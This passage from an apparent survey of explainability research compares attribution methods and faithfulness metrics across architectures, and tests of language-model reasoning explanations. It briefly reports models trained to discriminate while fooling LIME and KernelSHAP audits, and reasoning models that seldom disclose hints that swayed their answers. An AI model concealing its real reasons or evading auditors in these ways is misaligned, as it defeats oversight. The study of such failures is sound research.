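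Real methods are often more like copies of each other than independent methods. On long film reviews, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP had a τ of .94 for Neely's LSTM, because one is built from the other. For DistilBERT on the same reviews, their τ was .55. Sharing a calculation mattered more than sharing an aim, since Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had a τ of only .11 for DistilBERT, although both are meant to approximate Shapley values.

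Methods that calculate explanations differently can also make the same mistake. In Clark's experiment with watermarked photographs, all five methods highlighted the watermark in networks that had never learned to use it. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues caused a shared mistake deliberately, by training models that discriminate on real data but appear not to in LIME and KernelSHAP explanations. Both methods query the model with unusual combinations of features, and the model can behave differently on those, so an auditor who used LIME to confirm KernelSHAP would be misled by both.

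Agreement is still useful for narrower purposes. If two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity, a difference between them reveals a bug or too few samples. The low correlation between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP is a warning of this kind, since many users treat all methods called SHAP as interchangeable.

Disagreement can also show that a model's features interact. If a smooth model just adds up separate effects of its features, exact versions of occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients give identical scores for the same output and baseline, so any difference between their scores must come from interactions. The methods can still agree when features interact, because the effects of interactions can cancel out.

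Finally, agreement shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice of method. If five quite different methods all rank income first, a bank's analyst can report that result without settling which method is best. A framework for models of EEG recordings (measurements of the brain's electrical activity), published in September 2026, still treats consistency across methods as a sign of robustness. That is reasonable if "robust" means that the finding doesn't depend on the method, but not if it means that the explanation is faithful.

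### Consensus explanations and training for agreement

Some researchers try to remove disagreement by combining methods. WISCA (Weighted Scaled Consensus Attributions, 2025) puts the scores of several methods on a common scale and combines them, taking the model's class probabilities into account. The paper reports that WISCA matched the most reliable single method on synthetic data with known answers. This would help a user who doesn't know which method that is.

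Averaging works when the methods estimate the same quantity with separate errors. Otherwise the result depends on which methods the user includes. If the three attributions for the linear model above are each rescaled to sum to 1, their plain average is .48 for x₁ and .52 for x₂. Adding DeepLIFT with the feature averages as its baseline changes the result to .53 for x₁ and .47 for x₂. The order reverses even though DeepLIFT adds no new information, because on a linear model it duplicates integrated gradients with the same baseline. Averaging also hides disagreement that might have alerted the user to different baselines. Someone who wants to combine methods should first group those that measure the same quantity and count near-copies once.

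PEAR, which Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), changes the model instead. It adds a penalty during training:

training loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement between two explanation methods

The developer sets λ, the weight given to agreement. On three datasets, agreement improved on new inputs and between methods that the penalty did not include, but it traded off against predictive performance.

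This can be an improvement if the penalty makes the model simpler, with fewer interactions, because more methods will then describe it correctly. But the penalty applies to legitimate differences as well as errors. Gradients and input times gradient give different scores for x₁ + x₂ because they measure different things, and the model has no fault for training to correct. High agreement after such training is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the developer has optimised for agreement directly. Slack's models show that training can produce reassuring explanations while harmful behaviour continues, so a model trained with PEAR needs a separate faithfulness test, preferably with methods that the penalty did not include.

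## How architecture and task change the ranking of methods

The best explanation method for a small convolutional network may do badly on a transformer, or on the same network when the input texts are longer. Some methods do not run on some models.

### What the architecture permits

| Methods | What they need |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, sampled Shapley values | Only the model's outputs for altered inputs |
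| Saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients | Access to the model's gradients, which must not be zero nearly everywhere |
| GradCAM and its relatives | Layers that preserve the layout of the image, usually convolutional ones |
| Attention weights, and attention rollout, which combines them across layers | A model with attention, such as a transformer |
| LRP | A propagation rule for every operation in the network |
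| TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values quickly and exactly | A model made of decision trees |

A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods cannot explain it. An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs is limited to occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values.

Some newer methods run on more models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines relevance propagation for basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers. Its software handled all but one of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and audio, including Mamba, a language model built without attention. This coverage does not show that the method's scores are faithful.

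### Three text tasks and three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues made an early comparison that varied the method, the task and the architecture. The tasks used sentence pairs from e-SNLI, long film reviews, and tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. For each task, they trained an LSTM, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), which processes a few neighbouring words at a time. They trained each model five times with different random seeds, and explained the predictions with three gradient methods (saliency, input times gradient and guided backpropagation), occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME.

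They measured faithfulness, agreement with human marks, confidence indication, rationale consistency, dataset consistency and amount of computation, and averaged the results. The averages can be reproduced from the separate results by rescaling each measure so that the best entry scores 1 and the worst 0. The gradient methods in this table combine each word's gradients using the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares.

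| | Input times gradient | Saliency | LIME | Occlusion | Sampled Shapley | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | .796 | .781 | .809 | .523 | .479 | .201 |
| BERT, film reviews | .676 | .687 | .604 | .323 | .481 | .517 |
| BERT, tweets | .754 | .696 | .553 | .556 | .667 | .185 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | .881 | .875 | .571 | .554 | .460 | .209 |
| CNN, film reviews | .759 | .796 | .572 | .411 | .648 | .468 |
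| CNN, tweets | .636 | .631 | .681 | .594 | .630 | .384 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | .820 | .800 | .759 | .609 | .606 | .166 |
| LSTM, film reviews | .685 | .583 | .233 | .589 | .605 | .343 |
| LSTM, tweets | .693 | .704 | .630 | .681 | .526 | .225 |

A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of architecture and task. Guided backpropagation won the last combination, with a score of .720. LIME won two, but it did worse than random scores for the LSTM on film reviews. Input times gradient was never more than .045 behind the winner, which makes it the safer choice for someone who can't test the methods on their own model.

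The averages hide large differences between the properties. LIME had the best average on e-SNLI with BERT because it did best on rationale consistency and confidence indication. Faithfulness was measured by the area under BERT's performance curve as words are removed, where lower is better. LIME scored 48.1 and input times gradient 37.1, while random scores got 56.1. A user who cared mainly about faithfulness would have done better with input times gradient.

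The film reviews are a more serious case. Random scores got a high average with BERT partly because they took almost no computation, and partly because no method was clearly more faithful. The best method, saliency, had an area of 49.05, compared with 49.26 for random scores, and its standard deviation across the five BERT models was about 9. Saliency ranked first on film reviews with BERT mostly because it took little computation, agreed with human marks and had high rationale consistency.

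Occlusion had the worst area of all, 69.0, so removing the words it ranked highest did less damage than removing random words. Long reviews are repetitive, and masking one word among hundreds hardly changes the output, as with "awful" in the toy review. That could make occlusion's ranking nearly random, but it doesn't explain why the result was so much worse than random.

The areas are also hard to compare between architectures. Atanasova and colleagues found the highest faithfulness for the CNN with most methods, and suggest that its simple design makes it easier to explain. On e-SNLI, input times gradient had an area of 31.6 for the CNN and 37.1 for BERT. But BERT was the better classifier (an F1 of .892 against .768), so its curve starts higher and encloses more area. Dividing each area by the starting performance gives .41 for the CNN and .42 for BERT, which removes most of the CNN's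 apparent advantage.

### Turning gradients into word scores

A gradient method's ranking can depend on how it merges the hundreds of values for each word into one score. On e-SNLI with BERT, input times gradient had an average of .796 with the L2 norm and .364 with the mean. With the mean, its faithfulness was no better than random, so a user who had tried only that version would have rejected one of the best methods in the study.

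Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean smooths out the differences among so many values. Positive and negative values also cancel in a mean. For example, 3 and −3 have a mean of 0 but an L2 norm of 4.2. The choice made little difference for saliency here (.772 with the mean, .781 with the norm), possibly because common saliency software discards the signs before the averaging step.

Transformers can make the cancellation almost complete. They contain normalisation layers, which rescale a word's list of numbers to a standard size, so doubling every number in the list changes nothing. Suppose a word has only two numbers, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4, and the output is the first number after rescaling:

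f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²) = 3/5 = .6

The gradients are .128 and −.096. Multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of .384 and −.384, which sum to zero although the output is .6. The scores sum to zero for any output calculated only from the rescaled numbers, because the sum measures the effect of increasing all the inputs by the same small percentage, and the layer removes that effect. The L2 norm of the two scores is .54.

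BERT normalises the vector representing each word right after adding information about the word's position. If an explanation method multiplies the gradient by the values entering that normalisation layer and averages the products for each word, the average is close to zero no matter how much the model relies on the word. This may partly explain the poor results with BERT.

The L2 norm has the disadvantage of discarding the sign, so a word that counts against the predicted class can score as high as one that supports it. For the CNN on film reviews, the mean version of input times gradient predicted the model's confidence with an error of .071, compared with .160 for the L2 version.

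### Recurrent networks and transformers

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested input times gradient on two models that follow written directions through photographed buildings. One is a transformer and the other is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Removing a word only at the step being explained would be a poor test, because the model may retain information about it from earlier steps. So they removed words from the first step onward, forced the model along its original route, and measured how much the probability of its original move fell at the step they were explaining.

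The table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for the dataset with longer instructions, in buildings that the models had not seen in training.

| | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 33.8 | 22.0 |
| Attention weights combined with the size of each word's vector | 35.9 | 26.0 |
| Saliency, L2 norm | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| Input times gradient, signed sum | 33.3 | 52.4 |
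| GradCAM | 35.4 | 45.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.4 | 49.9 |

Input times gradient ranked last on the transformer and first on the recurrent network. On the dataset with shorter instructions, it ranked fourth on the transformer and second on the recurrent network. Chen, Yang and colleagues do not explain why it did so well on the recurrent network. The cancellation in normalisation layers would account for part of the difference, since this version of the method adds up signed values. The two models also differ in their training, so architecture may not be the only cause.

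### Relevance propagation in transformers

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) argues that gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable mainly because of attention heads and normalisation layers. It proposes treating the attention weights and the divisor in a normalisation layer as constants during the backward pass. In the example with two numbers, the divisor stays at 5, so x₁ gets 3/5 = .6 and x₂ gets 0, and the scores sum to the output again. A later set of rules, AttnLRP, also passes relevance back through the attention weights instead of holding them fixed.

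These rules did well in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which explains models trained on gene activity in individual cells. Relevance propagation was the most faithful method for every architecture in a test that masked highly ranked genes. With the AttnLRP rules, its scores ranged from .945 to 5.140 (higher is better), while those of attention rollout ranged from −.002 to .885. In one of the models, the newer and older rules for attention heads produced nearly identical gene rankings (correlation .999) when the relevance scores came from the same cells.

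*Revisiting LRP* points out that even the existing versions adapted for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about each word's position. The relevance that should go to position is then lost, so total relevance is no longer the same at every layer.

### Photographs, scans and point clouds

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods using 20 metrics for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. They tested the methods on two-dimensional images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (sets of points that outline a solid object). For each type of data they used three datasets and three architectures, one of them a transformer. Because raw scores from different metrics are not comparable, they ranked the methods on each metric and compared the ranks.

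Within one type of data, the rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or architecture to another. GradCAM and its relatives were an exception, probably because the late layers they use do not store the same kind of information in every architecture. LRP's ranking also differed greatly between CNNs and transformers, and Klein and colleagues advise against using it for transformers. But they tested it on transformers with an older, general-purpose rule, because the rules they used for CNNs did not conserve relevance there. Their advice therefore applies to that version of LRP, and the results on single-cell models suggest that it does not extend to rules written for attention.

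The type of data changed the rankings much more. On 2D images, LIME had a median faithfulness rank of 16 out of 17. On point clouds, its median rank was 6 out of 14, and its average rank was the best of any method. KernelSHAP also did better on point clouds. Both methods first divide an image or scan into regions, and finding a good division for each image is slow. GradCAM and related methods were less faithful on scans than on 2D images, where their maps were finer.

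Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients (also called Grad-SHAP) as a first choice and describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. That description fits its results on flat images, but on point clouds its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, behind seven other methods.

Some rankings depend almost entirely on the metric. For flat images, a method that filters attention weights using relevance propagation came first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. Its average rank would make it look mediocre, even though it didn't rank near the middle on any of the six.

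Metrics can also favour whole families of methods. The three complexity metrics treat every pixel separately, so they give GradCAM's smooth patches high complexity scores, although Klein and colleagues find these patches more localised and less noisy to look at. Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) similarly argue in *NObSP* that tests that remove single pixels use the wrong scale for maps like GradCAM's, which score regions. They remove whole regions instead, and conclude that no metric is neutral between families of methods.

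### Graph networks

For some architectures, perfect faithfulness may not be worth having. A graph neural network takes a set of linked items, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and an explanation usually selects some of them. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove that perfectly faithful explanations are completely uninformative for ordinary graph networks that are injective, which means that they never give two different graphs the same internal representation. Changing any atom changes the representation at least slightly, so a perfectly faithful explanation must include every atom that could matter.

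The proof does not cover modular graph networks, in which one part selects a piece of the graph, which serves as a built-in explanation, and another part predicts the label from that piece. But *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such explanations can be unrelated to how the network reaches its label. This could happen, for example, if the selecting part computes the label itself and encodes it in its choice of atoms, much as the pattern of missing words can reveal the label in ROAR.

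### Equally accurate networks with different stability

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, all with an AUROC above .99. They used two methods related to GradCAM to produce attribution maps for each network before and after fine-tuning, and compared the maps only for the 2,430 X-rays that every network classified correctly both times. They define stability as the overlap between the two maps' highlighted areas, measured by intersection over union, and also report the correlation between the maps.

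| | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | .699 | .690 | .368 | .345 |
| InceptionV3 | .777 | .643 | .220 | .386 |
| ResNet50V2 | .519 | .383 | .403 | .506 |

InceptionV3 had the highest overlap under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the highest under Grad-CAM++. Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowered the overlap by 1.3% for DenseNet201, 17.3% for InceptionV3 and 26.2% for ResNet50V2. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201 is less affected because each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers. They conclude that any claim that a model's explanations are stable should name the attribution method.

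The correlations show that the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of method. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap but the highest correlation with both methods, and InceptionV3 has the highest overlap and the lowest correlation with LayerCAM. Overlap favours maps that highlight a large area. Two unrelated maps that each cover a random 80% of the image have an overlap of about .67, compared with .18 if each covers 30%. A change in the maps may also be correct, because fine-tuning changes the model.

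The study covers one task, three convolutional networks and two closely related methods. This is enough to show that stability does not depend on the model alone, but not enough to recommend DenseNet201 for other tasks.

### Comparisons on large language models

Many recent comparisons on larger language models come from papers that introduce a new method, and the new method usually wins. For example, *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports better faithfulness for its own method on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Llama 2. Such results show that a method can work on several models, but its inventors chose both the tests and the methods used for comparison.

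*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests one change to five existing attribution methods. A language model often writes intermediate steps before its answer. If it first writes "12 apples" and then doubles this to answer "24", an ordinary attribution for "24" may give most of the credit to "12", which the model wrote itself. The attribution graph traces "12" back to the words of the question. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this change improved all five methods in all 40 comparisons, across two metrics and two datasets. The average improvement on mathematics problems was 16%. The comparisons aren't independent because they share models and examples, but the consistent gain across five methods suggests that it comes from the task, in which the answer depends on text the model has already written.

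The tests are still open to the objections about off-distribution inputs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) evaluates attributions on six language models by replacing tokens (words or parts of words) with zeros. In Hase and colleagues' experiments on smaller models, zeros disturbed the model much more than a mask token did. Plain gradients avoid such inputs, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts gradient methods as unfaithful too, because they describe the effect of tiny changes rather than the effect of removing words.

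Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found no method clearly better to recommend than the others. They used attribution methods to score features that a second network had extracted from a language model's internal activity, then switched these features off or amplified them to measure their real effects on the output. Scores from Shapley values, integrated gradients and input times gradient correlated with one another at .42 to .80, but they agreed poorly with the measured effects. Most of the associations that did appear were no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

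### Which rankings carry over

A result is more likely to hold for a new model if it recurs with different data and metrics, and if something in the calculation explains it. For example, signed input times gradient did poorly on transformers in both the navigation experiment and Bastings's test with planted shortcuts, and normalisation layers are a plausible cause.

LIME has difficulty with large inputs because a fixed number of altered copies must cover more words. With 3,000 copies, as in Bastings's test, LIME has about 110 per word for a 27-word sentence pair, but fewer than 4 per word for an 835-word review. Its estimates for the review will be much noisier unless the user generates more copies. LIME's place in a ranking therefore depends partly on the computing budget.

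Raw attention weights are a poor default, though not always the worst choice. They did badly in the navigation experiment and had lower comprehensiveness than LIME on all seven *ERASER* datasets. But in Lu and Ma's study they had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients for BERT on topic classification.

The claim that gradient methods are best for text classification has a narrower basis in Atanasova's averages, which favor methods that need little computation and include neither integrated gradients nor relevance propagation. It also holds only when the gradients are merged suitably. Someone with a BERT classifier for 800-word documents could use those results to rule out the mean version of input times gradient. They would still have to run a removal test on their own documents before trusting saliency, because it was no more faithful than random scores on the film reviews, the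 closest match in that study.

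## Explanations of large language models

A large language model can explain its answers in its own sentences. The model usually writes a free-text explanation after the answer, when a user asks for the reason. In written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, the model writes out its steps before answering. Each word a language model produces depends on the words before it, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it is written first.

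Removal tests need a ranking of the input's features, which free-text explanations don't provide. A sentence such as "rest is good for health" may not correspond to any word in the question, and an explanation can omit whatever determined the answer. So researchers change the input, the reasoning or the model, and check whether the explanation and the answer respond as they should.

### Adding an influence to the input

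Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question adds that a professor favours C. The added remark probably changed the answer, so a faithful explanation should mention it. The score is the share of such switches where the explanation mentions the remark.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, disclosed the hint in only 1–20% of cases. Young (2026) found higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%, across 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A model's training predicted the rate better than its size did. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier comparison found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one kind of hint and one benchmark.

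Some of the variation may come from the grading. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, leave hint tests out of their experiments because the results depend on what counts as acknowledging the hint. For example, a text might note the professor's view but insist that the chemistry points to C. Graders could reasonably disagree about whether this is an acknowledgement, because the text mentions the hint but denies its influence.

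Chance also limits the score. For example, among 100 questions that the model first answered with something other than C, it might switch to C 5 times when it answers again without the hint and 25 times with the hint. About 5 of the 25 switches would then have happened anyway, so a model that reported its reasons with perfect honesty would disclose the hint in only about 20 of the 25 cases, or 80%.

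A variant for free-text explanations inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input. The explanation fails if the model's answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the new word. This test is easy to automate but also easy to pass, because an explanation that copies out the whole question will always include the new word.

### Altering or cutting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) proposed four ways of interfering with written reasoning:

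- **early answering:** cut the text off partway and ask for the answer;
- **adding a mistake:** make one step wrong and let the model continue from there;
- **filler:** replace the whole text with dots;
- **paraphrasing:** reword the beginning and let the model continue.

If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change when the text is cut, wrong or missing. It should not change after paraphrasing, which keeps the meaning. Newer versions measure the change in the answer's probability:

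score = P(original answer, with the original text) − P(original answer, with the altered text)

Sun and colleagues applied all four to Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The average score was .155 for filler, .121 for early answering and .097 for adding a mistake. Replacing all the reasoning with dots lowered the probability of the original answer by only 15.5 percentage points on average.

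Other experiments locate the influential parts of the text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes one in which damaging a step no longer affected the answer after 70–85% of the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used 100 continuations to measure the importance of each sentence, and found that the influential ones were those that involved planning or backtracking.

A text can score low even if it correctly describes the model's calculation. For example, a model that writes "seven plus three is ten, plus two is twelve" will also answer 12 without writing anything. A text can also score high when it omits the source of the model's conclusion. A model that follows the professor's hint might write a chemical argument for C and then rely on that argument. Damaging the argument would change the answer, but only the hint test would detect the hint's influence.

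### Removing the knowledge behind a step

A model may also use a fact without having to read it in its own reasoning. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model's weights instead of the text. For each step of the reasoning, they take a copy of the model and train it to find an informative word in that step less likely, which should weaken the knowledge behind the step. The copy then answers the question again. Sun and colleagues use two scores:

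strict score = 1 if the answer changes for at least one step, otherwise 0

graded score = (number of steps for which the answer changes) / (number of steps)

If the answer changes for one step out of five, the strict score is 1 and the graded score is .2. The strict score favours long texts. Suppose each round of training has a 5% chance of changing the answer through general damage to the model. A text of two steps then has a 10% chance of getting a strict score of 1 by accident, and a text of ten steps has a 40% chance. The expected graded score is .05 in both cases.

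Sun and colleagues report that about 95% of the texts that pass this test also count as faithful under tests that alter the text. The significance of that figure depends on how many of the texts that fail also count as faithful. The method can only test knowledge that the text states, so it misses hints that the text doesn't disclose. It also works badly for mathematics and code, where weakening a number or an operator can disrupt the same operation in unrelated problems.

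### Comparing the inputs and predicting the model

CC-SHAP, by Parcalabescu and Frank, calculates Shapley values for the words of the input twice, once for the answer (a) and once for the explanation (e). The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

CC-SHAP = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖e‖)

The score is 1 if the answer and the explanation depend on the same words in the same proportions, but it does not account for how the explanation describes those words. For example, an explanation that describes "awful" as a compliment could depend on the same word as the correct answer, "negative".

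Forward simulation does depend on the explanation's content, because an observer uses it to predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations significantly improved prediction accuracy for every model it tested, a more favourable result than those of the hint tests. The gains did not hold on every dataset. On Moral Machines, a set of moral dilemmas, explanations made Gemma 3 12B harder to predict, with a normalised gain of −30.4% (95% confidence interval −44.9% to −17.4%).

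### Testing the tests on edited models

Chan and colleagues measured a metric's diagnosticity, the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher, by using random scores as the less faithful explanation. This doesn't work for free text, because random text isn't an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edit the model's knowledge to make two versions, one in which Berlin is the capital of France and another in which London is. Both versions answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

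They made most of their edits by adding the new fact to the prompt, and they wrote the explanations to fit the edits. The table gives the diagnosticity of five metrics for written reasoning on two tasks, fact-checking and counting the objects in a category. Guessing would score .5.

| | Fact-checking, Qwen 2.5 7B | Fact-checking, Gemma 2 9B | Counting, Qwen 2.5 7B | Counting, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
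| Filler | .824 | .280 | .432 | .266 |
| Early answering | .752 | .416 | .468 | .286 |
| Adding a mistake | .493 | .405 | .579 | .417 |
| Paraphrasing | .561 | .563 | .609 | .581 |
| CC-SHAP | .559 | .598 | .539 | .506 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable metric, but it beat guessing significantly in only five of the eight combinations of task and model. No metric beat guessing significantly on questions that need several reasoning steps. That task had only 200 examples, though, so a score of about .56 could be luck.

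The scores far below .5 are harder to explain as noise. For Gemma, the filler metric scored the unfaithful explanation higher in most pairs. One possible reason is that the edited fact is already in the prompt. Deleting an explanation that repeats it has little effect on the model's answer, whereas deleting one with a different false fact removes a second reason to answer "No". The metric would then give higher scores for new information instead of faithfulness.

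Forward simulation and the random-word test scored close to 0 in every case, mostly because of ties. Measuring probabilities instead of changed answers raised filler's score on fact-checking with Qwen from .008 to .824.

Filler's score fell from .824 to .459 when Zaman and Srivastava edited Qwen's weights instead of its prompt. They report a correlation of .91 between the fact-checking results under the two editing methods, but it is that high only because forward simulation and the random-word test scored near zero under both. Among the other six results, the correlation is about −.37. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these metrics are unreliable, but it doesn't establish which of them is best.

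The edits can also fail. A successful edit should make the matching explanation less surprising to the model than the other one. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the analogy results are weak evidence about the metrics.

### Training a model to score well

If the metrics all measured the same property, training a model to improve on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun and colleagues built FaithMATE to test this. It samples several pieces of reasoning for each question, scores them with one metric, and trains the model either to imitate the best or to prefer the best to the worst. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA. Higher scores are better, except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is 0.

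| Metric used in training | Early answering | Adding a mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .121 | .097 | .155 | −.022 |
| Early answering | .148 | .122 | .154 | −.004 |
| Adding a mistake | .119 | .191 | .163 | −.038 |
| Filler | .167 | .138 | .179 | −.011 |
| Paraphrasing | .150 | .097 | .175 | −.012 |

Training on the added-mistakes metric nearly doubled the score on that metric, but slightly lowered the early-answering score and moved the paraphrasing score further from 0. Across three models and two training methods, training on one of these four metrics improved another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. If the metrics were unrelated, one would expect about 36 improvements on each dataset.

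Sun and colleagues suspect a conflict between paraphrasing, which rewards a stable answer, and the other three, which reward a sensitive one. Training on added mistakes made paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. This is weak evidence of a conflict, since a fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 12 tosses about 19% of the time.

Training on the knowledge-removal test carried over better to the text-based metrics, improving them in 47 of 55 cases, so Sun and colleagues recommend knowledge removal as the training target. The 55 cases exclude the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained by imitation on LogiQA, which did much worse than the version trained on preferences.

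A model's score can improve after training without its text becoming more accurate. A model that had only become worse at answering without its reasoning would also score better on the filler test. Training for other goals can lower the scores. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy.

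Disagreement between metrics also affects anyone who uses a metric to select explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* used two metrics to pick a model's most faithful explanations as examples for the model's prompts. Accuracy rose slightly on average, but it fell for some combinations of task, model and metric.

### Features inside the network

An explanation can also refer to something inside the model instead of words in its input. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things. One in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle such mixtures. It rewrites the list h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

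h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ, with most of the a's equal to 0

Each pattern dᵢ is a feature, and aᵢ measures how strongly it is active. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts in which it is most active. If these are all complaints, the feature gets the name "complaint".

The name describes when the feature is active, but the feature may have no effect on the output. Madsen and colleagues point out that a feature can help to reconstruct h without being a unit in the model's own computation. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers set aᵢ to zero or increase it, rebuild the list, put it back into the model and let the model finish. They compare the output with the one from a rebuilt but unedited list, because rebuilding is inexact and slightly changes the output even without an edit.

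Suppose the model's score for "wonderful" as the next word, minus its score for "awful", is −2 with the unedited list. If setting "complaint" to zero raises this difference to −0.5, the feature was lowering it by 1.5, as its name suggests. If the difference stays at −2, the feature may be irrelevant, or another feature may carry the same information, as "dreadful" did in the toy review.

### Attribution scores for 116 features

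Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attributions with such interventions on GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the sentiment of a film-review sentence from feature activations. They computed attributions for the probe, then amplified each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how far its output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

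| | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Shapley values | .256 | −.054 |
| Linear probe, weights | .096 | .410 |
| Neural-network probe, Shapley values | .279 | −.157 |

Only .256, .279 and .410 are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shapley values gave a rough idea of which features had large effects but not of whether they pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful", while the probe's weights gave a rough idea of the direction of the effects but not of their size.

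The way Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the Shapley values probably explains why the direction was lost. For a linear probe, the average score of a feature with weight w is

w × (mean activation in the evaluated sentences − mean activation in the background sentences)

Both groups are random samples of the same kind of sentence, so the two means should be almost equal, and which one is larger is due to chance. With a weight of 2, means of .51 and .50 give a score of .02, while means of .49 and .50 give −.02, although the feature pushes the probe in the same direction in both cases.

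Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem. Among features active in a given sentence, these scores had an average correlation of .144 with the direction of the effect, which is better than the −.311 for the averaged scores but still weak.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested attribution scores using edits with a known effect. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, then checked whether the features whose activation changed had higher attribution scores. The AUROC was .792 for additions and .520 for deletions, where .5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Running the model with a missing word is therefore a better way to learn what that word would have done than relying on these scores.

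These results come from one layer of one small, old model, and the choice between two words serves as a proxy for sentiment. They are a reason to test attributions of internal features in other models, but they do not show how well such attributions work there.

### Controls for descriptions of features

A description can match the texts in which a feature is active and still reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe individual neurons of language models instead of autoencoder features. Their tests include detecting when a neuron is active, simulating its activity and writing new inputs for it. They also use random directions as baselines; these are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If a random mixture were just as easy to describe, there would be no particular reason to treat the neuron as a meaningful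 unit.

A stricter control would repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for attribution maps. Even an untrained network gives each word its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder trained on it could find features that respond to a single word, and the descriptions of those features would be accurate. Good description scores are evidence of learned concepts only if they exceed the scores for the untrained network.

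In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata doubts that the autoencoder is needed. He attributes the confusing neurons of early image networks to ordinary design problems and weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret once the design is improved. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers can test explanations on the network's own parts without worrying about what the autoencoder has added or lost.

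Madsen and colleagues instead built the concepts into Steerling-8B. Its last stage computes the score of every possible next word as an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. This sum shows how the concepts affect the output, but a conventional transformer determines which concepts become active, and that step needs a separate explanation.

### Translating internal activity into text

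Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary of features with a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn a list of internal numbers into text and another to turn the text back into numbers. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for reconstructing the original list accurately.

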